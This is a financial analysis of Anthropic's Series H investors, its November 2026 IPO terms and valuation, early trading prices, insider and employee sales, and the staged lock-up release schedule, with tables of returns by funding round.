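Few companies reach a Series H, and Fortune (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that most of those that had were familiar names, such as Facebook, Lyft and Slack. A late round doesn't guarantee an IPO, though. The data company Databricks went on to raise Series I, J and K in about two and a half years. Stripe raised a $6.5 billion Series I in 2023 so that employees could sell shares and pay their tax bills, though it said it didn't need the money. Fortune correctly predicted that Anthropic would almost surely not need a Series I, but it based this on reports of an IPO in the coming months, not on the mix of investors.

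A day later, *Anthropic Valuation Hits $965 Billion*, a blog post by the brokerage INDmoney, argued that the price was reasonable. It calculated that Anthropic was valued at roughly 20 times revenue, compared with 42 times for OpenAI and more than 90 times for SpaceX. But it used Anthropic's run rate and OpenAI's past revenue, which makes Anthropic look cheaper by comparison. The gap between the two companies was much smaller in Rolfes's figures.

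Some analysts were more interested in questions that the investor list couldn't settle. In a note on 9 June, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the S-1 to move it to somewhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. It didn't know whether the Amodeis would get control through a second class of shares, or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status. It also wanted a credible plan for using several computing suppliers after 2029, and expected IPO buyers to demand a discount without one.

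In *Anthropic's S-1*, the marketplace Augment tried to reconstruct the filing from public information and treated strategic holders such as Amazon as the most important part of the shareholder list. It also warned investors not to treat Anthropic's reported revenue or projected profit as audited results or as support for the valuation. Unusually, Tech Jacks Solutions interpreted the lead investors' commitments as a signal about the IPO. The day after Anthropic submitted its draft S-1, Garfinkle (2026) guessed that the stock market's reception of SpaceX would also affect Anthropic's IPO.

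### The terms of the offering

On 10 November, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised between $58 billion and $64 billion. The next day, Bloomberg reported that investors had ordered several times that many shares, with very large orders driving the demand (cited in Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn*). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, kept the same terms.

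On 18 November, Anthropic increased the offering to 980 million shares, 19% more than planned, and set the price at $83, 6% above the top of the range. The banks also used their option to buy another 147 million shares at that price. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Anthropic had met the extra demand in May almost entirely by selling more shares, but this time it also raised the price slightly.

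The price gave Anthropic a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as SmartAsset noted. Some reports gave much lower valuations because they counted fewer shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes its share counts from the final prospectus, which lists 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares after all the November sales.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 |
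|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 7.73 billion | $642 billion |
| Class A and Class N | 13.4 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Fully diluted | About 18 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

The $965 billion valuation in May also looks fully diluted, so it is comparable only with the last line. Comparing it with the middle line would suggest that Anthropic had gained just 15% since May.

### What the Series H investors made

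At the IPO price of $83 a share, Series H investors had gained 41% in a little under six months. They had paid $589.01 a share, but Anthropic exchanged each Class A and Class N share for ten on 17 September, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic carried out a ten-for-one stock split on 17 September* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial site. Each Series H share became ten shares that had cost $58.90 each, so the gain was $24.10 a share.

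A lead investor that put in $2 billion owned about 34 million shares after the split, worth $2.8 billion at the IPO price, a gain of about 40%. The gain would have been 19% at the bottom of the original price range and 32% at the top, so a noticeable part of the Series H investors' profit came from strong demand in the last week before the sale.

Anthropic's valuation rose 55%, from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion, but these investors earned less than that because part of the rise was money from selling new shares, which didn't make existing shares more valuable. The share price rose 41%, which would have made the company worth $1,360 billion if it had issued no new shares after May. In November, it sold new shares for $91.6 billion in the IPO and $26.0 billion in the private placement with its suppliers, bringing the total to about $1,478 billion. The remaining $22 billion or so is probably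 rounding and new share awards to staff.

Earlier buyers did far better. The table uses share prices from Forge and the amounts Anthropic announced, but for Series H it counts only the $50 billion that didn't come from the hyperscalers.

| Round | Price after the split | Invested | Worth at $83 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E, March 2025 | $5.61 | $3.5 billion | $52 billion | 14.8 |
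| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $13 billion | $77 billion | 5.9 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $30 billion | $96 billion | 3.2 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $50 billion | $70 billion | 1.4 |

The Series E investors put in one-fourteenth as much money as the Series H investors but gained more than twice as much in dollars. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), which draws on corporate filings, lists an earlier price of $30.00 for some Series D shares, or $3.00 after the split. Those shares were worth almost 28 times as much at the IPO. Still, the Series H investors' 41% return in under six months was very good, and at that pace they would double their money in a year.

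Most of the firms in Series H had also bought in earlier rounds, so their overall returns were much higher than 41%. Coatue, for example, spent $4.75 billion in three known purchases, including $2 billion in Series H, for about 148 million shares, adjusted for the split. At $83, those shares were worth $12.3 billion, a profit of $7.5 billion. Only 11% of that profit came from Series H, although the round accounted for 42% of the money spent.

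Coatue's earlier shares also reduced its risk in May. If Anthropic had listed at half the Series H price, Coatue would have lost $1 billion on its newest shares but only about $390 million overall. Capital Group, which had no known earlier shares, would have lost half of its investment.

### The first weeks of trading

The Series H investors couldn't sell at the IPO price, so their return depended on the market price. The table compares each price with the $58.90 per share they paid.

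| Date | Price | Gain for Series H |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 89% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 65% |
| 20 November, close | $88.91 | 51% |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 39% |
| 25 November, close | About $82.79 | 41% |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | 56% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | 81% |
| 3 December, during the day | About $120 | 103% |
| 8 December, during the day | About $117 | 98% |

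Anthropic's lowest share price was $73.85, in the week of 23 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price, the Series H investors were still up 25%, while those who had bought in the IPO were down 11% and anyone who had paid $111.50 at the opening was down by a third.

Reports disagree on a few of these prices. MarketWatch gives $88.30 for the close on 20 November, but *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes* (Dina, 2026) and other reports give an 8.5% fall that day, which fits $88.91. The $91.88 close that EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) dates to "Friday" must be from 27 November, not 4 December as the wording suggests, because a 15.9% rise from $91.88 gives almost exactly the $106.45 close on Monday 30 November. The article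 also says the shares rose 10.98% that Friday, so they must have closed at about $82.79 on 25 November, the last trading day before Thanksgiving.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a closing price of $119.68 and a high of $123.18 for 3 December. It came out three hours before trading ended in New York, so $119.68 is better treated as a midday price.

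Anthropic's shares fell in November during a steep decline in technology shares that had begun before the company listed. The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3% on Anthropic's first day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). CNBC reported that the index lost 10% that week, its worst since the start of the Covid pandemic. Singh (2026) noted in *Anthropic's $83 IPO* that when Anthropic fell 8.5% on 20 November, Nvidia fell about 14% and AMD about 13%. Nvidia was also reportedly under an accounting investigation, which complicates the comparison, but Anthropic still fell less than some of its suppliers.

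The recovery is harder to attribute to the market. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*, reported on 8 December that the shares had kept climbing while Nvidia and Oracle fell. AiSeek linked the rebound to a debate about Anthropic's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development, but did not show that any of these had caused it. Three weeks of trading is too little to establish what the company is worth, and the Series H investors' gain ranged from 25% to 109% in that time.

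Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion that day on a fully diluted basis. Moadel's article gives a market value of about $905 billion, which looks like it is below the valuation investors paid in May. That figure matches the 7.73 billion Class A shares at about $117 each, so it seems to leave out the Class N shares and any shares not yet issued.

### Who sold and who bought more

Almost all the shares sold in the IPO were new. Anthropic reported that existing holders sold the other 23,648,646. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to exactly that total. So no Series H investor sold in the IPO, nor did any venture firm from the earlier rounds.

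That doesn't show that the investors wanted to keep their shares. In August, The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* relayed a report that Anthropic might let existing shareholders sell, which SpaceX and the chip maker Cerebras had not done in their IPOs. Anthropic may have let only its founders sell. Each founder sold less than 2% of a holding of roughly 240 million shares.

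Some early investors did try to sell before the IPO. Dina reported that the broker JonesTrading was marketing up to $500 million of Anthropic shares at 3% to 5% above the IPO price. Dina didn't identify the sellers, and even the full $500 million would have been a tiny part of the company. Anthropic said it didn't recognise transfers it hadn't approved.

Employees had more freedom to sell than investors. Staff, former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders could sell up to about 315 million shares from the first day of trading. Dina put sales by early staff at $25 billion, which would be almost the entire allowance, worth $26 billion at the IPO price. MarketWatch cautioned that nobody could tell right away how many of them had sold, so the $25 billion may be what they were allowed to sell rather than what they sold.

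Google and Micron are the only Series H investors known to have bought more shares in November, both through the suppliers' private placement. The banks don't publish their IPO allocations, but other Series H investors very likely bought in the IPO itself, since fund families that already own a company's shares have often received more at its listing.

GIC promised to remain a large shareholder. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reported that venture firms also seemed in no hurry to sell, and that at least four of them were in line to make ten times their money or more. To earn that return at $83 a share, a firm must have paid an average of $8.30 or less, adjusted for the split. Series F cost $14.10 a share, so these firms must have bought mostly in Series E or earlier. Their willingness to hold is therefore weak evidence about a fund that paid $58.90.

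Venture firms can't hold shares forever, because their clients expect their money back. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early Anthropic investor that isn't on the Series H list, said the firm's job is to return money to foundations and endowments. So a fund may have to part with its Anthropic shares even if it praises the company's future.

### When the investors can sell

Anthropic and its banks arranged for the lock-up to end in stages over about a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists early releases 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the prospectus date of 18 November, the day before trading began. Counting from that date gives the same calendar MarketWatch published.

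| Release | Most shares that holders could sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, staff and some directors and officers |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Further stages after later results | The remainder |

The November release excluded the Series H investors because it was limited to people who worked for or advised Anthropic. The earliest release that could include them is on 15 December. It covers Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, so Anthropic can't have meant it only for staff.

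But any Series H investor could sell very little that day. The lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that Anthropic has not yet issued. If each release were spread evenly over all of them, an investor could sell about 2% of its shares on 15 December and about 8.5% by 2 February. A lead investor that bought 34 million shares in May could sell fewer than 3 million of them by then. The actual percentages depend on caps and conditions in the agreements, so they may differ between holders.

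The rules on reselling privately bought shares are likely to hold back the Series H shares for longer, until about 16 February, when Anthropic will have been filing public reports for 90 days. That wait doesn't apply to shares held for over a year, so unless Anthropic registers the Series H shares for resale, the first four investor releases are useful mainly to people who bought before 2026.

Altimeter, Coatue, D1, XN and GIC could sell some of their 2025 shares in December or January. The oldest shares held by Sequoia, Greenoaks and Dragoneer will not be a year old until 12 February, unless those firms bought before Series G. Capital Group's known shares all come from Series H. For these firms, the large release after Anthropic's 2026 results is the first that matters much.

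MarketWatch warned that the releases could push the share price down, because they would raise the number of tradable shares from 1.1 billion to about 2.75 billion by early February. The strong recovery in the following weeks doesn't refute this, since none of the investor releases had happened yet. The early releases are fairly small compared with normal trading in such a popular share. Traders exchanged 857 million shares on the first day, nearly three times the size of the 15 December release. The 1.7 billion shares due after the annual results are a bigger test. SpaceX's first release, in August, more than doubled its publicly tradable shares.

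Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, also thought that lock-up releases and insider sales could decide whether the shares stayed above $100. Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that the releases and sales could also contribute to a fall in the wider market. Both possibilities matter to the Series H investors because a large holder can't sell everything at the last quoted price. If they all tried to sell in the same week, they would receive less.

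### What the holdings reports can show

Series H investors can't sell their shares until mid-February, so holding them until then doesn't show confidence, whatever the investors say in public.

The first quarterly holdings reports to cover Anthropic are due by 16 February 2027 and will list positions as of 31 December. They will give outsiders their first broad view of how much of Anthropic the hedge funds and mutual fund managers own. They will show little about who chose to stay, because only one investor release will have taken place by the end of December.

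They could still show who bought more shares. Coatue's known purchases come to about 148 million shares after the split, so a much larger figure would point to purchases in the IPO or on the market. Fidelity's Contrafund owned the equivalent of 8.3 million shares in June, and Fidelity publishes that fund's holdings separately. Outsiders don't know how many shares most of the other investors held earlier, so they can't tell from a single report whether those holdings have risen or fallen.

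Reports for the end of March, due in mid-May, will be much more useful, since the Series H investors should by then have had several weeks when they could sell at least some of their shares. Venture funds will still need separate treatment, because they often pass shares on to their own clients instead of selling them. A fund's reported holding shrinks in either case, and the clients decide whether to keep the shares.
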